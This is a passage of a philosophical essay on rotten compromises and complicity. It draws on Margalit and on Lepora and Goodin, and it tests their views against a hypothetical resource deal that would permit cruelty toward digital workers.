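Some deals would make a person partly responsible for terrible wrongs. Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, calls an agreement rotten if it establishes or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation, and says people must not make one, whatever the consequences. One of his examples is the United States Constitution, which secured the union partly by accepting slavery and ordering the return of people who had escaped from it. He thinks rotten compromises are rare and most political compromises are good, even many that give up some justice for peace.

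Suppose a minority controls 1% of resources, and the majority offers it half of all resources in return for supporting a law that lets owners mistreat digital workers. Without the deal, the other 99% would go to worthless but harmless uses, and the future would have 1% of achievable value. With the deal, each unit of the majority's half would have a value of −0.2, compared with 1 for each unit of the minority's half, so the future would have 50% − 10% = 40%. A total utilitarian would accept. Someone else might agree that the deal makes the world better but refuse it because they think it wrong to help create a system of cruelty.

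Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. Lepora and Goodin (2017) describe it as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong, and the contribution can be more or less direct, frequent and reversible. On their account, complicity is sometimes the best choice available. A review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E Goodin*, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust. But Schindler dealt with a regime he hadn't created, while the minority's support would help to create the cruelty. Refusal is therefore much more reasonable here than if the majority already mistreated its workers and the minority were bargaining to protect some of them.

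Margalit's rule is also less absolute than it sounds. A review in Commonweal points out that he treats compromise with Stalin's regime as more acceptable than compromise with Hitler's, because Nazism attacked the idea of a shared humanity. When asked about cruel regimes with nuclear weapons, Margalit said a deal may be acceptable under coercion. That exception could be very large in a world where groups can make terrible threats.

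A person who may be wrong about her values may also be wrong about which compromises are rotten. If every group refused to deal with anyone whose projects it considered gravely wrong, few groups could trade. And if an agreement needs everyone's consent, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse, because whoever judges the agreement most harshly can block it. So it is safer to reserve absolute refusal for acts that almost every moral view condemns. Margalit's test of cruelty and humiliation comes close, but it considers only how a regime treats human beings and would have to be extended to digital minds and animals. Before refusing the majority's offer outright, the minority could offer to give up part of its half of the resources in exchange for dropping the law.
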